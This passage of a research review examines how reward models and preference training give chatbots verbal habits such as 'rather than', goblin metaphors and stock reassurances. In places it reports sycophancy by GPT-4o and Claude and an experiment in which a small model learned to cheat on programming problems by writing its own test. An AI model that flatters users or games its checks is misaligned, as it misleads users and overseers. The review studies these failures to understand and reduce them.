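None of these studies of jargon, one-word answers or automatically discovered biases trained a chatbot to see whether it picked up the wording. The closest evidence is the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. The reward model already penalized hedging, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose only with a length penalty. They trained the chatbot for 600 steps at β = 0.02, four times at each setting. By the exact formula, a penalty of only 0.1 points for a hedge would cut its odds to about 1/150 of their original value at that β, so confidence should have risen without the length penalty too. The training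 may have been too short to approach the exact solution, or the prompts may have given the chatbot few occasions to hedge.

With the length penalty, the chatbot's accuracy fell on open questions but stayed the same on a multiple-choice test, so a researcher using only the multiple-choice test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any correction on at least two reference models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy each time. A researcher could use the same procedure for a catchphrase by also reporting changes in its frequency.

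## Following one construction: rather than

Few researchers have followed a single phrase from chatbot text all the way to reward models. The most complete attempt by outsiders concerns "rather than". Olga Zamaraeva and three colleagues at the University of A Coruña kept meeting the phrase in papers they were reviewing, and in October 2026 they published a study of it, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. (NLP is natural language processing, their field.)

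"Rather than" belongs to a family of constructions that reject one alternative and assert another. The family also includes "not X but Y", "X, not Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "It's not X. It's Y."

### A sevenfold rise

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers from 2019 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, with 1,821 preprints from 2026 written for the same conferences. The rate of "rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per thousand words, and the median number of uses per paper rose from zero to six.

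"Instead of", the closest synonym of "rather than", fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per thousand words, while "X, not Y", another way of expressing a contrast, rose from 0.049 to 0.201. The true rise in "X, not Y" was probably about tenfold, because only 38% of a sample of the 2019 matches were genuine, compared with 94% in 2026.

Papers from 2026 mix human and chatbot prose, so the team also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. None of the prompts contained the constructions. The table gives uses per thousand words in papers based on 2019 abstracts. The human authors used "rather than" 0.11 times and "X, not Y" 0.04 times per thousand words.

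| Model | "Rather than", draft | Revised | "X, not Y", draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last two models wrote from a smaller set of abstracts. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than people did in 2019, while the two newer GPT models used it 15 to 18 times as often. Graphite found that GPT-6 Astra overuses corrective framing in web articles, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond science.

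Human authors do not seem to treat the phrase as a fault. In 793 preprints with more than one version, its rate rose slightly from the first version to the latest, and edits that added it outnumbered edits that removed it by two to one. Some of these authors may have revised with a chatbot. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with Claude and report removing ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

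### Which uses annoy readers

Two team members labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without being told which papers they came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and the other found none and 8.3%. The first marked 91 uses as annoying and the second 66. Only 19 were on both lists, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Even a low rate of annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.885⁶) of annoying that reader at least once. The team estimates that 51% of the actual papers contain a use that would annoy the first annotator, and 42% contain one that would annoy the second.

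Both annotators co-wrote the study and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Hiding the source helped, but a passage about prompting a large language model is easy to date, so comparisons among 2026 uses are safer to rely on. Annoying uses tended to praise the chosen option and disparage the rejected one. GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each passage presented each option, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average gap between the two ratings was 2.2 points in uses that annoyed the first annotator and 0.9 in those that did not. For the second annotator, the averages were 1.6 and 0.9.

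Another annoying kind of use is the disavowal, the team's term for when writers decline to make a stronger version of their own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In one set of 398 uses, the first annotator was annoyed by 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses, and the second by 21% of disavowals and 5% of other uses. The team found no disavowals among the 90 uses it checked from 2019 papers or among GPT-4o's 46 uses, but 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's uses were disavowals.

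### Chosen and rejected responses

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public preference datasets to see whether judges reward the phrase. For each construction, they estimated how much its presence multiplies the odds that a judge chooses a response, with length held equal. The last column compares each construction's rate in 2026 papers with its rate in 2019 papers.

| Construction | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | Change in papers |
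|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather than" | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 7.4 times |
| "Not only X but Y" | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.5 times |
| "X, not Y" | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 4.1 times |
| "Not X but Y" | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.3 times |
| "Instead of" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.6 times |

People favoured "rather than" more consistently than the AI judges did, which is the opposite of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found for flattery. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the judges may not account for the whole difference.

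At β = 0.1, the exact formula turns odds of 1.37 into a 23-fold rise and odds of 1.24 into a ninefold rise. The phrase is about 18 times as common in GPT-6 Sol's papers as in the original authors' papers, so a human preference of this size could in principle explain the difference. The proper comparison, however, would be with the same model before preference training.

However, these preferences do not predict which constructions became common. HelpSteer3's raters liked "instead of" slightly more than "rather than", and "not only X but Y" was the only form that did well in all four datasets, but neither rose nearly as much as "rather than" in papers. Companies train on private data that may differ from these datasets, and authors edit what chatbots write. Still, a general preference for contrast in these datasets would not explain why newer models use "rather than" in particular.

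At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.09 in the Tülu 3 data would make the phrase about 2.4 times as likely in a model trained on that data. The team had three saved versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from the same 100 abstracts. The first drafts contained 23 uses after supervised fine-tuning, 21 after DPO and 26 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The predicted increase from 23 would have produced about 55. Either training stopped well short of the exact solution, or the association in the data does not reflect a reward for the phrase itself.

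This evidence comes from only one small model writing one kind of text. On general Chinese prompts, Peng and colleagues did find that the same model used the Mandarin "not X, but Y" more often after DPO.

### One sentence in three versions

To isolate the phrase, the team scored altered copies of 424 sentences from real papers with four reward models from Skywork. An invented example shows the procedure:

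1. The original sentence is "We report the median score rather than the best of five runs."
2. The shortened version drops the clause: "We report the median score."
3. The filler version replaces the clause with one of about the same length that contains no contrast: "We report the median score across all five of the test sets."
4. The reward model receives the preceding sentence of the paper with a request for the next one, and scores each version as the reply.

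The original's score advantage over the shortened version includes the effects of both the contrast and the extra text. The filler's advantage over the shortened version estimates the effect of extra text alone, so the original's advantage over the filler estimates the effect of the contrast. The table gives the average score differences and the share of sentences in which each difference was positive.

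| Reward model | Original minus shortened | Filler minus shortened | Original minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 (89%) | 0.62 (76%) | 0.26 (71%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 (84%) | 0.54 (73%) | 0.29 (67%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 (89%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.63 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 (76%) | 1.33 (64%) | 1.13 (70%) |

All four reward models scored the original sentence higher than the shortened one, but between 54% and 70% of the difference was due to the extra text. Without the filler version, the test would have overstated the bonus for "rather than" by a factor of two to three. The remaining bonus is still substantial. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.26 corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, and a difference of 1.13 to 76%.

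That remainder may come from the clause's content and not from a bonus for the contrast itself. In the example, readers learn from the original that the researchers did not pick their best run, while the filler gives a less interesting fact about the test sets. A reward model could score the original higher for that information, however it was phrased. Each sentence had only one filler, written by Claude Opus 5.5, so the test cannot separate the effect of the clause's form from that of its content. Several fillers per sentence, including some that convey the same information without a contrast, would separate the two better.

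The 90 sentences from 2019 papers are another reason for caution. For these, the original's advantage over the filler was smaller for every reward model, and clear for only two of the four. If the reward models gave the words "rather than" a bonus regardless of context, they should have given it in these older sentences too.

The clause also raised the reward models' scores more in uses that annoyed the first annotator than in legitimate uses. With length held fixed, the difference ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 points and was statistically clear for three of the four models. There was no such difference for the second annotator. This comparison used the shortened sentences, not the fillers, so the difference could reflect the content of the annoying clauses.

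### Beyond one family of reward models

All four reward models come from Skywork, so they could share a quirk. Peng and colleagues tested the Mandarin construction on five reward models from different developers. They compared "not X, but Y" with "Y, not X", which changes only the order of the alternatives, and used only pairs that an AI grader had scored equally on general quality. With ties excluded, FsfairX, OffsetBias and a Skywork model preferred "not X, but Y" 73% to 78% of the time. ArmoRM did so 55% of the time, and InternLM2 only 36%.

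Some other reward models therefore share Skywork's tendency to prefer one construction in this family over another, but not all do. Each result rests on fewer than 70 pairs. The test also concerns word order, because both versions reject the same alternative. In English papers, the use of "X, not Y" rose more than that of "not X but Y", whereas most of these reward models preferred "not X but Y" in Mandarin.

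Peng and colleagues also asked whether evaluators can tell when the construction is needed. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often, relative to text length, as people did in a sample of Chinese text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a decision tree to judge 307 of the models' uses, checking whether the context had raised the rejected alternative and whether rejecting it gave the reader new information. It classed 46% as needed, 53% as correct but unneeded and 1% as wrong. Of 33 uses by people, 64% were classed as needed. Such judgements are difficult, and two human annotators agreed on only 77 of 100 cases.

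Claude then acted as a judge, comparing each original answer with a version that kept only the assertion. Its scores averaged 0.632 when the context called for the correction and 0.630 when it didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. GPT-6.1 Sol's preferences were weaker, but they didn't depend on context either. Claude called a sentence in one answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly. If a developer used such a judge to label preference data, training would favour the construction whether or not the context needed it.

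### Honesty, reasoning and word prediction

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the phrase is a side effect of training on pairwise preferences. Developers want models to seem honest and well calibrated, and a model can easily seem so by naming a bolder claim and declining to make it. A judge seeing a single response may read this as care, and it may become tiresome only over a whole paper.

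Some support comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 256,000 responses, each generated with a randomly assigned principle in the system prompt. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 1.15, of "not X but Y" by 1.34, and of "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim, by 0.68. Because the assignment was random, these differences can be attributed to the instruction.

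However, the effect on "rather than" is small and comes from 2023 models. An instruction in a prompt may also work differently from a training objective. Asking models to state their confidence did not make any of these constructions more common, so calibration itself is probably not responsible. Tülu 3 is harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because its AI judge explicitly rated honesty and the model still did not pick up the phrase.

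The conjecture also predicts that a model discouraged from using one form will turn to another. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers, "rather than" became less common and "X, not Y" more common. But the team checked Claude's revisions sentence by sentence and found little direct substitution. Opus 5.5 removed "rather than" from 92 sentences and replaced it with another contrast in only 21.

Cybernetic Forests' newsletter essay *It's Not Just X. It's Y* (2026) offers a rival explanation, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models that work through a problem in words often reject one answer before reaching another ("it wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday"). If those passages lead to correct answers, training reinforces them, and the pattern may spread to ordinary prose. The catchphrase would then be evidence of what helps models solve problems, not of any judge's taste.

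The essay offers no measurements, but the differences between models fit this account about as well as they fit the preference account. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol reason before they answer and use the phrase heavily, while GPT-4o does neither. The final stage of Tülu 3's training used checkable problems and did not raise the rate, but Tülu 3 is only one small model. A developer could test the two explanations by training separate copies of the same model, one with each method, and counting how often each copy uses the phrase.

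Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, reports a third idea from several experts. After "This is", the words "not just" are a safe continuation that lets the model put off choosing a striking description. This might explain "It's not X, it's Y", but it can't explain "rather than" or "X, not Y", where the description comes before the rejected alternative.

### Promotional text and differences between genres

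Federico Boggia's essay *Artificial Epanorthosis*, published in July 2026, suggests that the construction also comes from text models learn from before preference training. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting one's own words, often to replace them with something stronger. Boggia points out that the training text includes vast amounts of advertising copy and motivational posts, which are full of lines like "We do not sell products. We build experiences." He calls this influence plausible but unmeasured, and thinks preference training is probably the decisive cause.

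A model could have learned the construction from promotional text, but that does not explain the timing well. The web was already full of advertising when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which used neither "rather than" nor "X, not Y" more often than people did in research papers. Something later would have had to spread the construction from advertising to other kinds of writing.

Boggia compared human texts in seven genres with texts by three Claude models, and also included promotional texts written only by the models. The counts, given per 10,000 words, cover "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y".

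| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Promotional text | – | 26.4 |

The models seemed to overuse the constructions in speeches and underuse them in informal answers. Only these two differences reached the usual threshold for significance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches and essays are also at least a century old.

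False matches could distort the figures even more. In a check of the Italian version of the counting program, 82% of the matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text. If the English version has the same error rates, the genuine rates in oratory would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, which is an elevenfold difference instead of the twofold one in the table. In informal answers, the rates would be about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people, and the models' apparent underuse would almost disappear.

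If the differences between genres are real, any bonus for "rather than" probably depends on the prompt, as the bonus for lists did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Attempts to reduce the habit

Boggia also tested several ways to reduce these constructions in Italian text. Instructing the Claude models to write affirmatively cut the density by 72% in oratory and 70% in argument, to roughly the human rate. In promotional text, the drop was 48% and statistically uncertain. Generating six versions of each text and keeping the one with the fewest constructions cut the overall density by about two thirds. Asking the model to rewrite its draft removed them all, including any that the text needed.

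Preference training failed in this experiment. Boggia paired emphatic sentences with plain paraphrases, marked the plain ones as preferred, and used DPO to train a small add-on to a language model on 570 pairs. The model learned to rank its training pairs correctly, but the density in its Italian writing rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, ranking text correctly did not guarantee that the model would write that way.

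Supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions alone worked much better. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model, training on 797 examples cut the density from 75.4 to 1.7. The two attempts also differed in the amount of data and the size of the add-on, so we can't cleanly compare the methods. Still, if so few plain examples can nearly eliminate the construction, a similar number of emphatic ones could plausibly make it common.

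Because the add-on is separate from the model, Boggia could also apply it at partial strength. In a second run on argumentative prompts, the density fell from 51.3 with the add-on off to 12.3 at three-quarters strength, close to a human rate of about 12. At full strength it fell to zero. In promotional text, the density first rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength, then fell. Boggia measured only the constructions and did not systematically check whether the texts kept their meaning.

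## Goblins and other phrases: what developers have disclosed

Tests on public reward models can show that rewards can favor particular phrases, but only a developer can examine the reward that trained its chatbot. OpenAI did this for "goblin" and published the results on April 29, 2026. Much less is public about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, a stock phrase in ChatGPT's Chinese replies, and Claude's "You're absolutely right!"

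### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the chatbot's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

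Mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time the company sorted them by the personality that users had selected. The system prompt for one personality, "Nerdy", included instructions to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

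OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 and found that goblin mentions had risen by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under the "Quirky" personality, 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default. If mentions outside Nerdy rose by about 64% overall, GPT-5.2 had mentioned goblins only about three times as often under Nerdy as in other responses. A playful prompt might produce some goblins without training, but unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two versions, most of the gap between Nerdy and other responses in GPT-5.4 came from a change in the model.

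The company suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how reward signals had scored responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score responses with either word higher.

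That explained the goblins that appeared under the Nerdy prompt but not those that appeared without it, because the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and the company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model as a whole.

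One would expect equal proportional increases if training had raised the word's output score by the same amount under every prompt. For a rare word, adding a constant to the score multiplies the frequency by a constant, so a word might go from appearing in 1% of responses to 4% under one prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.04% under another.

The figures for released models fit this less well, since mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default. One possible reason is that most default mentions under GPT-5.2 were legitimate, for instance in answers about fantasy games. If only one default mention in 60 had been a tic, a 40-fold rise in tics would have raised the total by about 64%. Mentions also fell under two other personalities, "Efficient" and "Professional", perhaps because their prompts discourage all metaphors.

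### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contained goblins, so the model wrote more of them. The company then used model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause.

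GPT-5.5 may therefore have inherited its catchphrase from an earlier model, just as a model trained on GPT-4o's output could inherit "underscore". OpenAI does not say how much of the habit came from imitation, or whether GPT-5.5's own training still used the Nerdy reward.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as often as other users did, this alone would have cut goblin mentions across ChatGPT by about two thirds. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. It made both changes together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, researchers could not tell from that which change mattered more.

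Neither change could help GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction became public a few days before the explanation, when OpenAI posted a file from Codex's code. The instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, was never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI later published a command that let users launch Codex without it.

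TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) shows that the habit was still visible on May 5. During a long conversation about a presentation, ChatGPT came up with a "spreadsheet goblin", a "filesystem goblin" and a file-format goblin in a necktie. One conversation can't establish how often this happens, especially since a model that has used a word once is likely to use it again in the same conversation. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, which would be the natural test of whether they worked.

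### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders could not have done this investigation because it used the actual reward of a commercial model, responses from its training run, and usage data that linked the word to a single setting. Researchers studying "underscore" and "rather than" have had to combine evidence from different models and raters.

But the 76.2% figure, like the earlier percentages for bold text and lists, shows only the direction of the bonus, not its size. The 40-fold rise under Nerdy would need a bonus of about 0.37 if β was 0.1, or about 0.04 if β was 0.01, according to the amplification formula. OpenAI has not published the bonus or β.

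*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of rewards for humor, reports how often a similar exploit raised the score and by how much. Its reward relied on an audience model, which continues the conversation as the other person, and a reply scored well if laughter was a likely reaction. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the laughter part of the score in 88% of 500 conversations. The average gain was 6.36 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the predicted weight of laughter by about 580.

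*Comedic Fool's Gold* also tested a fix that doesn't change the chatbot's output. The researchers removed laughter cues from the text before scoring it, so the cues could no longer raise the score. The cues covered by the filter lost their advantage, though some others kept part of theirs. A developer could hide "goblin" from a reward model in the same way, but the chatbot might then start mentioning another creature that the filter doesn't cover.

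OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets and reward signals Codex examined. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If there were only 21, a reward unaffected by mentions of creatures would do at least that well by chance about 1.3% of the time, and at least one of 20 such rewards would do so about 24% of the time. The company had other reasons to suspect the Nerdy reward before the search, so a coincidence is unlikely. With several hundred datasets, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

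A more serious problem is that responses to the same task differ in more than one word. A response that compares a bug to a goblin is probably more playful throughout than one that doesn't, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The response may have scored higher for its overall playfulness, not for the word "goblin". The tests of "rather than" had the same problem with length, which accounted for more than half of the apparent bonus. OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "bug" or "glitch" in a few thousand responses and score both versions. It could also score a version with a comparison that doesn't involve a creature, to test whether the reward favors goblins specifically or metaphors in general.

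If the Nerdy training rewarded playfulness, it would still have caused the goblins, but the remedy would be different. Penalizing "goblin" would leave the model with the same incentive to be whimsical, and it could start overusing another whimsical word instead. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had already become tics alongside the goblins.

The account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was a model trained on human choices, an AI judge with a rubric, or something else. People may have enjoyed the goblins, or a grader may have taken them as a sign that a response was following instructions to be playful. The investigation supports the claim that responses with the word received higher rewards, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was raters' taste, an accident of the data or overly broad generalization.

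The company does not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward. Two training runs that differed only in that reward would show how much of the habit the reward caused, both under the Nerdy prompt and under other prompts.

### Can a habit spread from one personality to the rest?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the transfer step on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They collected thousands of ordinary questions with answers that mentioned a goblin. For example, the answer to a question about the time in Perth included some ancient goblin wisdom. For each of 15 system prompts, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on these answers, then measured how often that copy mentioned goblins under other prompts. One of the 15 prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

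How much goblin mentions spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. Trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen copy mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When a model learned to mention goblins under a distinctive character, it did so almost only under that character. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under one of three other prompts. The table shows the average share of answers that mentioned a goblin.

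| Training on goblins | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the nerdy sentence was the only training prompt, the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than elsewhere. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to everything else. The last row suggests a possible way to reconcile them. If ChatGPT already had a slight tendency to mention goblins by default, training under the Nerdy prompt could have strengthened it everywhere. The fine-tuning loop would also have spread the word if OpenAI reused Nerdy responses without the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't say whether it did.

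To explain the pattern, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas for particular prompts. They represented each persona by the model's average hidden state over 10,000 web texts. The further a training prompt's persona was from the default, the more the habit was confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across four habits.

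These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's transfer happened during reinforcement learning. In the same paper's only reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test, under a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer. It cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt and 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. So a habit learned through reinforcement learning can spread widely, but a programmer prompt may be much closer to the default persona than a nerdy mentor prompt is.

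A developer can also keep a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues penalized the model for any change in its answers under the default prompt while training it under another. In the Qwen copy trained as a "helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the share of answers with goblins under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A similar penalty might have let OpenAI keep goblins in the Nerdy personality without their spreading to the default one.

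### What outsiders made of the goblins

People first tried to explain the goblins after the Codex instruction had spread on social media, but before OpenAI gave its account. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, describes about an hour of tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, mostly with ten samples per prompt. When asked for a creature starting with "g" with no system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten, and the other models never did. With the Codex prompt, which contains the instruction against creatures, GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times out of ten and GPT-5.2 once. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins, once each. The author took this as evidence against an artifact of RLHF, since one would expect such an artifact to show up in these answers. The author leaned towards a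 different explanation, that the goblins come from a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

OpenAI's data suggest the opposite. The tests missed the habit partly because the goblins appeared in metaphors, and a question about creatures doesn't call for one. Ten samples also have about a 60% chance of missing a word that appears in 5% of responses. The tests didn't use the Nerdy prompt either, the one setting that would have made the pattern obvious. An outsider's reasonable experiment can therefore suggest that the reward isn't the cause, even when the developer later finds that it is.

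Other proposals concern where the word came from. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Andy Ayrey's guess that heavy reinforcement learning on code was responsible, because good engineers talk about mysterious faults as "cursed" behaviour. A commenter on the post noted that programmers have long populated their systems with small creatures, including a gnome in an early Unix manual. OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly across ChatGPT. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture provides the vocabulary.

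These proposals are compatible with OpenAI's account. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes occasionally, so something other than the reward must have caused the first mentions of goblins. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Some users trace it back to April 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company was still planning to offer a choice of personalities. If those users are right, the Nerdy reward amplified a habit that had another origin.

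### GPT-4o's flattery

That post was about a different problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. In its first post about the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one published on May 2.

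OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, a change in how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

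This could happen without a change in any existing reward signal. Suppose the main signal gives flattery −0.2 points, users' ratings give it +0.5, and the total reward is a weighted average. Flattery then earns −0.13 points if the ratings have a weight of 10%, and +0.08 if they have a weight of 40%. At β = 0.1, the 10% weight cuts the odds of flattery to about a quarter of their former level, while the 40% weight more than doubles them. A researcher who tested each signal separately would find the same biases before and after the update.

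Small-scale tests before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A mismatch between paid raters and users can't be the whole explanation, because users' own reactions had been encouraging. Those immediate reactions were a poor guide to what would be good for users over many conversations, just as a catchphrase that pleases someone once may not please them the hundredth time.

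The rollback lets outsiders compare two versions of the same chatbot, and OpenAI's explanation identifies a plausible cause in the reward. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not report the effect of removing only the new reward, or how often the chatbot used particular phrases. Outsiders can conclude that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic and that the mixture of rewards probably contributed, but not that the thumbs-up ratings rewarded any stock phrase.

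### "I will catch you steadily"

When writing in Chinese, ChatGPT often offers emotional support with a phrase that translates literally as "I will catch you steadily". *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, by Wilkins, relays reporting on the phrase by Zeyi Yang of *Wired*. Chinese users found it so common and irritating that they made memes of ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall. ChatGPT also habitually uses a phrase meaning "help me cut it once", an advertising line from the shopping platform Pinduoduo.

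The explanation Wilkins passes on is close to the typicality account, in which the people who judge responses unknowingly favour familiar wording. It fits the advertising line better, since Chinese internet users have seen that line many times, but familiarity alone would not explain why a judge would want a slogan in an answer. Max Spero, who runs the AI-text detector Pangram, says developers can teach a model that a phrase is good writing but don't know how to teach it that the phrase stops being good after ten uses.

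None of this evidence concerns the reward that trained ChatGPT. The memes show that many people noticed the phrase, but not how often ChatGPT used it or what share of those uses were out of place. Researchers could collect ChatGPT's replies to people describing a loss and to people asking about a spreadsheet, and compare them with what Chinese speakers write in the same situations. They could also use open reward models to score the replies with and without the phrase, as Peng and colleagues did for the Mandarin "not X, but Y".

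### "You're absolutely right"

*Bug Report* (pr337h4m) describes the same kind of indiscriminate reassurance in Claude Code. It says that version 1.0.51 used "You're absolutely right!" or "You're absolutely correct!" in a sizeable fraction of responses, and it proposes further reinforcement learning, a new system prompt, or removing the phrases altogether. Any of these might work whatever the cause, so a later decline in the phrases would not show what had caused them.

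*Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, a summary of the report for developers, names RLHF as the root cause because human raters tend to prefer agreeable responses. This diagnosis is the summary's own, not Anthropic's, but it is plausible, especially since AI judges in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues strongly favoured flattering versions of an answer. One of those judges was an older Claude model, but it was acting as a grader and was not the reward used to train Claude Code.

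Anthropic has published more about sycophancy than about the phrase. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* adds that the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. It quotes Anthropic's tentative explanation that Claude "is trained to be helpful and empathetic" and has more difficulty staying neutral under pressure after hearing one side of a story.

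This puts the cause in training without naming a stage or a reward. It also doesn't fit the exchange in the bug report, where the user put no pressure on Claude and just agreed to its suggestion. To reduce the problem, Anthropic created synthetic training examples based on the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other areas too. Good examples can suppress a habit whatever caused it, so the drop doesn't show whether a reward created this one.

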